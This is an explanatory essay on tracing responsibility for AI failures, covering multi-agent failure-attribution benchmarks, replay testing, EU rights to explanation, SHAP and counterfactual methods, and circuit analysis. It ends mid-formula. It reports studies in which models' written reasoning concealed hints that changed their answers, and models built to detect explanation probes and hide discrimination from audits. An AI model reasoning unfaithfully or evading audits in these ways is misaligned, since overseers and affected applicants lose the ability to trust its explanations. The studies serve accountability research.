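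Suppose the loan officer's manual had said that 2 per cent of recommended refusals were wrong. An officer who believed this would have a degree of blame of 0.02 for confirming a refusal without checking it. If the manual had also warned that 30 per cent of recommended refusals for freelancers were wrong, an officer who took note of the warning would have a degree of blame of 0.30 for confirming a freelancer's refusal unchecked. The measure can be based on what this officer believed or on what a careful officer would have believed, and choosing between them is a legal and moral decision. Even after that choice is made, the degree of blame is not a measure of culpability, because it does not take the officer's duties into account.

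### Asking a language model to find the culprit

The loan calculation was easy because the model had three yes-or-no variables and known equations. When several AI agents work on a task together, the log can run to more than a hundred steps, and nobody knows the equations. Researchers have therefore tried giving the log of a failed task to a language model and asking it which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step.

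In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built Who&When, the first standard test for tracing failures to their cause. It has 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs, and were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. A mistake counted as decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, and if several mistakes qualified, the experts chose the earliest. They judged whether a correction would have worked by reading the logs, without running the corrected versions.

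The best method for identifying the agent named the right one in 53.5 per cent of cases, compared with about 21 per cent for random guessing. A different method was best at identifying the step, with an accuracy of 14.2 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy for steps was close to zero.

Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on Who&When logs in October. The same month, in *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) tested a method that checks, for each important handover between agents, whether the receiving agent introduced an error or only passed one on. In one of their examples, a program correctly found the two places a question asked for, but the next agent misread one of them and carried the mistake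 into the final answer. The distinction would also clear the loan tool's scoring model, which used the income figure it received without altering it.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best methods of 2025, all logs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5, shorter logs | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5, longer logs | 82.1% | 35.7% |
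| Guo and colleagues, longer Who&When logs | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues, average over five sets of logs | 66.8% | 57.6% |

The percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with a sample of only 28 longer logs, in which case one log would change the result by 3.6 points. The average from Guo and colleagues covers 1,228 failed runs, but researchers had planted the errors in three of the five sets, and planted errors were easier to find. The method did best on one of these three sets, where it found the step with the planted error in 80.9 per cent of cases.

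Results also vary a lot with the model and the instructions. *ReCast* (2026), another October paper, asked three recent models to check logs one step at a time, and they scored between about 11 and 32 per cent. In November, *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traced errors backwards from users' complaints. It reports a relative improvement of 37 per cent over the best earlier method on the shorter Who&When logs and 14 per cent on the longer ones.

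A bank might use such a tool to decide which log entries to read first. Using it to decide who pays would be reckless, because even at the best of these averages, the tool names the wrong agent in a third of cases.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

These accuracy figures rest on the assumption that each failure has one correct culprit. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with MP-Bench, a new set of 289 logs. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2 per cent were marked by all three, and 56.1 per cent by just one. Pairs of experts differed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. Some of this disagreement came from different ideas of how the task should have gone. For example, one expert might expect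 an agent to search the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting from code.

In and colleagues conclude that language models scored badly on earlier tests because those tests accepted only one cause for each failure. When they compared the models' rankings of suspicious steps with the experts' combined rankings, the models did far better than chance. On the longer logs, the best model scored 0.44, against 0.13 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

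This can only be part of the explanation, because accuracy has improved on the same single-culprit labels. The best step accuracy for the shorter Who&When logs rose from about 26 per cent in 2025 to 52 per cent in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, and for the longer logs from about 9 to 39 per cent. The older models must therefore have been part of the problem.

Some disagreement comes from definitions. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures. When an agent makes a mistake that a later agent was supposed to catch, the benchmark attributes the failure to the later agent. In the original loan case, where the summary was the only fault, the Who&When rule attributes the failure to the summary because it was the earliest decisive error. The TraceElephant rule attributes it to the officer if checking summaries was the officer's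 job. Both rules are defensible, and a log can't show which one to use.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) measured how much accuracy depends on the definition of the decisive step. When the researchers told a language model that the decisive step in a certain kind of failure was the point where the agent gave up, its accuracy on one set of logs rose from 41 to 85 per cent. Most of its earlier "errors" came from using a different definition.

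The same study found that always naming the last step would be right 96 per cent of the time on one set of logs. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found a benchmark in which the way researchers planted errors revealed the faulty step 99.7 per cent of the time. Guo and colleagues removed a similar clue, present in 636 of 811 runs, before their test. High accuracy therefore means little unless researchers also report how accurate such shortcuts would be. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some logs in a successor to Who&When have several acceptable answers.

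Better records make failures easier to trace, but only to a limited extent. When Chen and colleagues gave the language model each agent's inputs as well as its outputs, the model correctly identified the agent responsible in 65.9 per cent of cases and the step in 30.3 per cent. Without the inputs and the description of the system, its accuracy for the step fell to 17 per cent. This supports logging the instruction that contained the word "regular" as well as the summary that followed from it.

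### Rerunning the failure

An investigator who can rerun a system can test what a correction would have changed. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use reruns to score diagnoses. Their agents handle refunds, product recalls and stock in a simulated online shop. A language model reads the log of a failed run, picks one step and proposes a different action. The researchers restore the shop to its state just before that step, substitute the new action and let the original agent continue. They do this five times. As a placebo, they also let the agent continue five times from the same point with its original action.

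In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. With a corrected email, the agent completed the task in five out of five attempts, compared with one in five for the placebo, so the correction scored 80 points. The placebo was needed because agents sometimes succeed on a second try. When the researchers restarted runs at random steps with the original action, 27.7 per cent of attempts succeeded, so without the placebo a worthless diagnosis would have seemed to work about that often. The best of 13 models averaged 51.3 points over 62 failures, and none of the differences between models was statistically significant.

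Canale and Soulis point out that a change that repairs a failure does not necessarily identify its original cause. The loan officer could have corrected the refusal by overriding it, but that wouldn't have revealed that the summariser drops freelance income.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, want anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history to support the claim with reruns, or with a method that others have checked against reruns. They also want proof that the reruns are faithful, because a restored run can diverge from the original. In their experiment, they saved the state of a simulated task at 24 points, restored each state and continued the task with fixed rules instead of a language model. The simulated tools failed at random. The restored runs diverged from the original at 9 of the 24 points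 when the tools' failure rate was 5 per cent, and at 20 of the 24 points when it was 20 per cent.

The saved states had identical hashes, and five copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, so comparing the copies would not have revealed that they diverged from the original run. They diverged because the saved state did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that position too, all 24 runs matched the original. The divergences never changed the task's final result in this experiment, but they could have misled someone trying to explain a particular step.

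### Separate findings of duty, breach, causation and harm

*AUDITA*, from August 2026, combines the record-keeping, the degrees of responsibility and the reruns in one system. It works in five stages:

1. **Signed messages.** Each agent, machine or person signs every message, names the earlier messages it acts on and states what effect it should have. A recorder seals the messages in a tamper-evident log.
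2. **Production gate.** The software discards any message whose effect never happened or never reached the harmful outcome, such as a command that a safety lock stopped.
3. **Graded cause.** It searches for the smallest sets of remaining acts and omissions whose removal would have prevented the outcome, and calculates degrees of responsibility. Omissions include a required "stop" command that nobody sent.
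4. **Replay.** It reruns the incident without each proposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a margin chosen in advance.
5. **Findings.** For each party, it reports which duties applied, whether the party breached them and how much its conduct contributed, along with the harm that resulted.

The degree in the third stage is $1/(|X|+|W|)$, where $|X|$ is the number of acts in the joint cause and $|W|$ is the number of other facts held as they were. For the two loan faults, $|X|=2$ and $|W|=0$, so each fault again has a degree of 1/2.

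The final stage keeps causal responsibility and culpability apart. Applied to the loan, with the duties assumed for illustration, the findings might look like this:

| Conduct | Breach of duty? | Degree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software company's tool omits income | Yes, if the company had a duty to include all income | 1/2 | Culpable |
| The bank enters the wrong cut-off | Yes, it broke its own lending rules | 1/2 | Culpable |
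| The officer confirms without opening the statements | No, if the bank did not require it | 1 | Involved, not culpable |
| The software company skips its security tests | Yes | 0 | Breach that made no difference |

The researchers present such findings as input to a court or insurer, not as a division of liability. The findings depend heavily on the list of duties. When the researchers changed only the duties and kept the causal facts fixed, the verdict on culpability flipped in 69.8 per cent of their incidents. If no standard limits how often a summary may omit income, the software company may have no duty to breach, no matter how many applicants the bank wrongly refuses.

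They also prove that if people can follow every duty and still make honest mistakes, no standard based only on the record can both clear everyone who followed their duties and catch everyone whose wrong output caused harm. Applying a standard that did both would require working out the right answer to the original task.

### How well it performed

In the main test, three language-model agents worked on each school mathematics problem, another combined their answers, and the researchers introduced faults. They measured each method's error by adding up the differences between the degrees of responsibility it reported and the correct ones. The error was 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit, 0.170 for *AUDITA*, and 0.159 for a version of *AUDITA* without access to the correct answers to the problems. The best alternative, a method from game theory that averages each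 agent's contribution over many combinations, had an error of 0.223. This method did better than *AUDITA* when the agents used the smallest language model, with an error of 0.041 against 0.111.

Between 95 and 98 per cent of these harmful incidents had two causes, an agent that gave a wrong answer and a combining agent that should have stopped that answer from being chosen, so a method that identifies only one cause will miss the other.

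The researchers also built over 1,000 simulated robot incidents with structures drawn from 42 public accident records. The system recovered the degrees exactly. In 300 accidents where nobody was at fault, it blamed no one, while language models blamed someone every time, even though "none" was listed in the instructions as a possible answer.

The researchers calculated the correct answers from the same theory of responsibility that the system uses, so these results are less impressive than they sound. The tests show that the software applies the theory accurately and that naming one culprit can't represent shared causes, but not that a judge or an injured worker would accept the theory. All the evidence comes from simulations, with no physical robots or commercial systems. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of the system named the right agent in 40.8 per cent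 of cases, no better than the same language model reading the log directly.

Running time is another limit. The search took 0.92 seconds with eight interacting candidates and 62 seconds with 14, roughly doubling with each added candidate. At that rate, 24 candidates would take about 18 hours.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The system's guarantees depend on three assumptions.

| Assumption | What fails if it is false |
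|---|---|
| The system can be rerun exactly | Replay gives only statistical evidence for a cause |
| All influence between the parties passes through the recorded channel | The system may clear someone who acted outside it |
| Nobody has stolen a signing key | A signature no longer proves who acted, so an innocent party can appear to have breached a duty |

The researchers tested the second assumption by moving 31 per cent of the coordination between agents to unrecorded channels. On their scale, 0.157 of the responsibility was no longer visible, but no party received more blame than it should have. A phone call from a manager at the bank telling officers to stop checking statements would have the same effect.

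Even when all keys are safe, a dishonest participant can make an innocent one a cause of the harm. The dishonest participant might issue the harmful command only if the other party sends a message, which makes that ordinary message a real but-for cause. In 600 simulated attacks of this and a similar kind, the innocent party's degree always rose to 1, but the system never found it culpable, because it had breached no duty.

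The assumption about exact reruns is the hardest to meet in the loan case. The investigator would need the same model weights, software and random settings, and would have to run one request at a time on an otherwise idle server. Processing several requests together changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which causes rounding differences that can alter the output. A bank whose summariser runs on the model company's servers controls none of this, and the company may have replaced the model by the time the applicant complains.

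The alternative is to rerun the summariser many times with and without the suspected cause. To keep the chance of a false finding below $\alpha$, *AUDITA* requires the observed fall in risk to exceed the chosen margin by at least

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of reruns of each version. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and 100 reruns each, this is about 30 percentage points. With 1,000 reruns each, it is about 9.

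Suppose the summariser omits the freelance income in 80 of 100 reruns when the instruction says to summarise "regular" income, and in 30 of 100 when it says "all" income. Even with a margin of 10 points, the 50-point fall is large enough to support a finding that the wording makes omissions more likely. It doesn't prove that the wording caused the omission in this applicant's case, because the summariser also omitted the income in 30 of the "all" reruns, so it might have omitted hers under either wording.

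## Can a single decision be explained to the person it affects?

Investigators can use logs and reruns, but an applicant turned down by a bank usually has only the bank's letter. She wants to know why the bank refused her and whether she has grounds to object. EU law gives her several rights to an explanation.

### What the law entitles her to

Article 86 of the AI Act will entitle the person affected to "clear and meaningful explanations", but not before December 2027 and only where no other EU law already gives them that right. Two other EU laws already do so for loans.

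One is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It lets someone subject to a decision based solely on automated processing demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The bank could argue that this right doesn't apply because a loan officer made the decision. But the Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role, as SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts. The officer confirmed the refusal after 18 seconds, which makes it easier to argue that the score had that role.

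The other law is the revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026. According to SmarterArticles, a borrower can ask for an explanation, human intervention and a review whenever a credit assessment involves any automated processing of personal data.

The leading judgment on "meaningful information" is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The scoring company told her only that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information she received suggested her credit was very good, but the profile behind the refusal rated her not creditworthy.

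The Court ruled that the company must explain to the customer "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer sees.

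An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted the company to disclose more, including the formula and a year of scores calculated in the same way, so that the customer could check the explanation she was given. The Court didn't adopt that list, but it pointed out that the ordinary right of access lets people check whether the data about them are correct. This may be the most useful right for the loan applicant, because a copy of her data would show a monthly income of 1,450 euros, and she would see the mistake without knowing anything about the scoring model.

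On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases in which people had asked the credit bureau SCHUFA to explain their scores. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that SCHUFA won the appeals and a lower court must rehear the cases. But the judges also held that if a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. Hubrig (2026) warns in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* against dismissing the rulings as outdated merely because SCHUFA is already replacing its scoring model.

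Regulators have also punished bad explanations. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros. The company's automated system had rejected applicants with good credit scores, according to the Enforcement Tracker. When the applicants asked why, the company sent them boilerplate, according to datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

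### What different people need from an explanation

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish three purposes an explanation can serve. Justification concerns whether the bank should be using the model at all. Recourse is advice on how to get a better result next time. Contestability means having enough information to demand that the bank revoke this particular decision. "Earn 500 euros more a month" is useful recourse for someone whose income the bank recorded correctly, but the bank recorded the freelancer's income incorrectly, so the advice would have her try to earn more when she doesn't need to.

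In the loan case, three people would ask for an explanation, each with a different question.

| Person | Question | Useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Is the refusal wrong? If not, what could I change? | The data the bank used and the few factors that decided the case |
| Loan officer | Should I overrule the tool this time? | The summary next to the statements, and a warning about freelance income |
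| Court | Did the bank act lawfully, and is its explanation true? | Logs, test results and, if necessary, trade secrets |

In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC says Article 86 explanations should let people challenge decisions effectively. This standard is demanding because an explanation can describe the model accurately without giving the person affected any grounds to challenge the decision.

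### Dividing a score among its inputs

Most explanation methods are post-hoc, meaning a separate procedure produces the explanation after the model gives its output. One popular approach divides the output among the model's inputs, or features, using a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains of a joint project.

Let $N$ be the set of features and $v(S)$ the model's score when it knows only the features in $S$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

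$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

It is the average change in the score from adding feature $i$, taken over all the orders in which the features could be added.

For example, a simple model might use two features, income and postcode, to produce a score where higher is better. The score is 0.50 with neither feature, 0.40 with income alone, 0.45 with postcode alone and 0.20 with both. Adding income changes the score by −0.10 if it comes first and by −0.25 if it comes after postcode, an average of −0.175. Adding postcode changes the score by −0.05 if it comes first and by −0.20 if it comes after income, an average of −0.125. The two averages add up to −0.30, the full change in the score.

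A model usually can't run with a feature missing, so the software fills the gap with a value from a reference applicant, called the baseline. Somebody has to choose the baseline, and the explanation depends on that choice. The table uses the same model and applicant throughout.

| Baseline | Starting score | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical income, typical postcode | 0.50 | −0.175 | −0.125 |
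| Typical income, her postcode | 0.45 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Her income, typical postcode | 0.40 | 0 | −0.20 |

All the rows are correct, and they differ because each compares her with different people. A bank that wanted to avoid discussing postcodes could compare her with her neighbours and truthfully report that her postcode made no difference.

The number of combinations also doubles with each added feature, so a model with 20 features has more than a million. SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values, therefore often estimates them.

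Even an exact Shapley value shows only how the model used the number it received. The bank could correctly tell the freelancer that her income lowered her score. Unless it also told her which income figure it had used, she would have no reason to suspect that half her income was missing.

### What would have changed the decision

The Court's suggestion about different data resembles what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation, such as "we would have approved the loan if your income had been 5,000 euros higher". Software searches for an altered application $x'$ that the bank would have approved and that is as close as possible to the real one, $x$:

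$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \le c$$

Here $f$ is the estimated risk, $c$ is the bank's cut-off, and $d$ measures how different two applications are. Someone has to choose $d$ too, for example by deciding how many euros of debt count as much as 100 euros of income.

Suppose the faulty summary was the only error, and the bank would have approved the application with either a monthly income of 2,400 euros or monthly debts of 50 euros instead of 310. Either fact would truthfully explain the refusal, and the bank chooses which one to send. If it mentions income, the applicant will notice the mistake at once, because she earns 2,900 euros. If it mentions debts, she may start paying them off and never learn of the mistake.

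Huang and Grote conclude that single counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. They propose letting people test a limited number of changes they choose. The applicant could then enter her real income and see the result change.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) object more generally that counterfactuals and the other common methods can expose errors in similar cases but give too little ground for overturning the decision itself. For example, an explanation might show that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's chances. That looks absurd, so the model is probably wrong about some applications similar to hers, but it isn't necessarily wrong about hers.

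They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a bank by its own standards:

- **Incorrect feature values:** the bank used wrong information, and correcting it would change the decision.
- **Predictive multiplicity:** other models with equally good support give this applicant a different answer.
- **Neglected overruling evidence:** a fact the model never considered would reverse the decision.

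The freelancer has the first kind of evidence, and to use it she needs her data and a corrected rerun, but no explanation of the model's reasoning. Predictive multiplicity is harder to use because a bank could reply that borderline cases always depend somewhat on the choice of model and that it has to choose one. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to all three kinds of evidence.

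### Models simple enough to read

A bank could avoid post-hoc explanations by using a scoring model that people can read directly. A short scorecard might work like this:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Monthly income below 2,000 euros | 2 |
| Debt payments above 20 per cent of income | 1 |
| Missed payment in the past year | 3 |
| **Refuse at** | **3 or more** |

With the incorrect income figure of 1,450 euros and debts of 310 euros, the applicant gets 3 points and the bank refuses her. With her real income of 2,900 euros, she gets no points. She could do this calculation herself, and the result doesn't depend on the choice of baseline.

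The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can't match the original model in every case. If it did, the bank could use the explanation instead of the model. So the explanation must sometimes be wrong, and the person reading it can't tell when. Rudin also argues that when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as income and debts, readable models aren't generally less accurate. In one example, a few rules about age and criminal record predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts.

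The usual argument for complex models, that they are more accurate, is weak for tables of meaningful numbers. Bell and colleagues cite growing evidence that transparent systems lose little or no accuracy, and a bank that claims otherwise can be asked to show a comparison on its own data.

The reply is much stronger for text and images, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. Nobody has written a short scorecard that summarises bank statements as well as a language model does. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that point to similar parts of stored training images, which helps, but a person still has to judge what makes the parts similar. The bank could easily replace the credit tool's scoring model with a scorecard, but the error arose in the summariser, which would be harder to replace.

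### Explanations that disagree or mislead

Another common method, LIME, creates random variations of an application, records the model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights serve as the explanation. Because the variations are random, running LIME twice on the same application can give different weights.

Researchers have also repeatedly found that LIME, SHAP and similar tools can rank different features as the most important for the same prediction, and sometimes differ on whether a feature helped or hurt. This is partly because the tools measure slightly different things, as with the baselines. An applicant who receives one explanation cannot tell that another tool would have produced a different one.

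A company can also exploit these tools to hide discrimination. LIME and many versions of SHAP test a model on invented applications, which often look different from real ones. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that detected the invented applications and treated them fairly, while discriminating against real people. The explanations showed little or no sign of the discrimination. A signed copy of the model and tests on real applications would make this deception harder.

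*AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared methods for attributing predictions to features in tabular data and found that none was best in all conditions. It warns against choosing a method by reputation, because a plausible but inaccurate explanation can harm people who use it to contest a decision. A bank should therefore test its chosen method on its own model, ideally on cases where it already knows which inputs mattered.

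### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to calculate which explanation method to choose. From 30 surveys they selected ten widely used methods that work with any type of model. They rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness (how closely an explanation matches what the model computes), robustness and complexity. They used ChatGPT-4o to draft the ratings, then changed all of them after reviewing the literature.

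They then read the Act to decide which properties each provision requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. A method's score for a provision is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{g=1}^{m} w_g$$

where $m$ is the number of groups in which the provision requires anything, and $w_g$ is the weighted average of the method's ratings on the required properties in group $g$, divided by 5. Article 86 has requirements in all three groups. Articles 13 and 14 require nothing on complexity, so the scores for them average only faithfulness and robustness. Methods of the wrong kind drop out beforehand. For example, a chart of the model's average behaviour can't explain one refusal.

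To satisfy Article 86, an explanation must include the features that mattered to the decision and leave out those that didn't. It must also be stable, short and partly resistant to manipulation. SHAP is rated 1 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, for an overall score of 0.80.

| Provision | Highest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation for the affected person (Art. 86) | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
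| Information and oversight for deployers (Arts. 13–14) | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence plots, 0.65 |
| Technical documentation (Art. 11) | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence plots, 0.70 |

Anchors looks for a short if-then rule that is enough to produce the decision. RuleSHAP builds a set of rules using Shapley values. Partial dependence plots show how the average output changes with one feature.

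To test the ranking, Sovrano and colleagues raised and lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2. The scores moved a little, but the order of the methods stayed the same. However, they did not vary the ratings, which are more open to dispute. With their formula, SHAP would still come first for Article 86 if any one of its ratings fell by a point. Anchors is much less secure in second place. If RuleSHAP's rating for brevity rose from 3 to 4, its score would rise to 0.73 and it would overtake Anchors. DiCE, a tool for generating counterfactuals, already ties with RuleSHAP.

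SHAP's lead also depends on favourable conditions. Its top marks for faithfulness are for exact Shapley values, not estimates, and its good mark for stability assumes a fixed model and input. The stability mark does not reflect the choice of baseline, which changed the contribution of postcode from −0.20 to zero in the example above. Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not prove compliance, and they have not yet tested the scheme in real deployments. The scheme seems most useful as a checklist. A high score would be a poor reason to send an applicant a SHAP chart, since the Court has suggested that a sentence on how different data would have changed the result may be enough.

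### Can a language model explain itself?

Shapley values and counterfactuals suit the scoring model, which has a few numerical inputs. The summariser processes pages of text. It could be prompted to explain why it left out the freelance income, or the reasoning it generated before its answer could serve as the explanation. An applicant could understand either one, but it explains the decision only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes how the summariser actually produced its output, because the Court asked for the procedure "actually applied".

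In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. In the rest, the models gave other reasons for their answers.

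In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

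The same model did very well on one test and badly on the other, which is possible because a model can give consistent answers without mentioning something that influenced them. The hint test is closer to the loan case, where the word "regular" in the instructions may have influenced the summary without appearing in the reasoning. Both studies used models that are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) still lists stated reasoning that doesn't match the actual computation among the failures of AI agents.

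A model's written reasoning is better treated as a claim to test than as an explanation. If the summariser writes that it ignored payments labelled "transfer", the officer can look for those payments in the statements, and an investigator can change the labels and rerun the summary several times. If the missing income then appears in most of the reruns, that supports the stated reason. If nothing changes, the reason was probably false or incomplete, and the bank shouldn't repeat it to the applicant.

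## Can a model's internal workings serve as evidence?

A model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer, but the calculation that produced the answer includes everything that did. Anyone who has the credit tool's language model on their own computer can record every number it computes while it summarises a bank statement, but there are billions of these numbers and none is labelled. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out which parts of a model do what. If it succeeded, the software company could show a regulator how the summariser comes to leave out a payment, as well as how often.

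### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model splits text into words and word fragments, called tokens, and passes them through a stack of layers. Within each layer, parts called attention heads carry information from one token to another, and a block of neurons then processes each token separately. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The output, called the neuron's activation, determines how strongly the neuron adds its own fixed pattern of numbers to a running total that later layers use.

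A feature is a property of the input that the model's internal numbers, called activations, represent, for example that a payment is a salary. A single neuron can respond to several unrelated features, which makes models harder to read. In an early image model, researchers found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than features stores unrelated features in overlapping groups of neurons. Many researchers therefore stopped reading neurons directly and trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a much longer list with only a few active entries at a time. They hoped that each entry would be one feature. The list only approximates the original activations, so part of the model's computation stays unexplained.

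A circuit is a small part of a network that is said to carry out one behaviour. The idea goes back to *Zoom In* (2020), in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues looked for meaningful algorithms in the connections between neurons.

### Finding a circuit by switching parts off

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Their procedure has five steps:

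1. **Choose pairs of inputs.** After "The parents" the model should continue with "are", and after "The parent" with "is".
2. **Choose a measure.** Here it is the gap between the model's scores for the right verb and the wrong one.
3. **Estimate each neuron's effect.** Switching off every neuron in turn would take too long. The researchers instead calculate how fast the gap changes with a neuron's activation, and multiply that by the difference in its activation between the two sentences.
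4. **Keep the neurons with the largest effects.** These are the proposed circuit.
5. **Test the circuit.** The researchers switch off all the other neurons, by setting each to its average activation over many sentences, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

Let $m(M)$ be the average gap for the whole model, $m(C)$ the gap with only the circuit working normally, and $m(\varnothing)$ the gap with everything switched off. The circuit's faithfulness is

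$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

For example, if the gap is 5 points for the whole model, 4.5 for the circuit alone and 0 with everything off, faithfulness is 0.9. A second score, completeness, uses the same formula with the circuit switched off and the rest of the model on. If the gap is then 0.5, completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, because the behaviour remains without the other neurons and disappears without the circuit.

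About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both. Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require the model to work out which state a city is in before naming that state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step, and changing those neurons' activations changed the model's answer.

### What a circuit would add to a technical file

Annex IV of the AI Act lists what a high-risk system's technical documentation must contain, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". The annex doesn't mention circuits, and a provider could try to meet this requirement by describing the system's design and test results. Adding a circuit would be worthwhile only if it provided information that the design and test results don't.

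Studying a model's internal workings may help predict its behaviour in cases nobody has tested. Suppose the software company finds that the summariser drops freelance income, and that the responsible circuit reacts to irregular payment dates. The summariser would then probably drop income for seasonal workers and landlords too, even if the test files included neither group. Once somebody has thought of seasonal workers, though, testing the summariser on their statements takes less work than studying its neurons and gives a more direct answer.

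Internal evidence has a clearer advantage when nobody knows what to test. Suppose a phrase that appears in one bank statement in a million makes the summariser report double the applicant's income. A test on 10,000 random statements has about a 1 per cent chance of including the phrase. If researchers could read the whole network, they could find the mechanism without guessing the phrase. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues for more practical interpretability research, but describes credible proof that a model lacks a dangerous mechanism as "currently largely unsolved", even when the model's weights are public.

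### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

An account of a model's general logic is also poor evidence if another competent analyst, using the same tool on the same model, would have filed a different one. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how often that would happen with GPT-2 small, a model released in 2019. The model's task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the bank, and Tom gave a form to", where the right answer is "Anna".

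Finding a circuit involves many choices, such as what value to give a part that is switched off and how good a circuit has to be. Mahale took seven such choices, collected the options that published software offers for each, and set out to run every workable combination. Mahale fixed the plan and made it public before the main run. One of the seven methods for ranking connections crashed every time on the software library's own standard task, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them, the rule for choosing a circuit's size accepted no circuit. The other 7,561 each produced one.

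A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim like one a provider might file for the people overseeing a system. The claim gave the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). All nine possible claims occurred. The two most common were "early layers, distributed", at 41.1 per cent, and "late layers, sparse", at 28.5 per cent. These two claims contradict each other about where the same model does the same task.

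Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two different combinations of settings lead to different claims. If $N$ is the number of combinations and $n_c$ the number that lead to claim $c$, then

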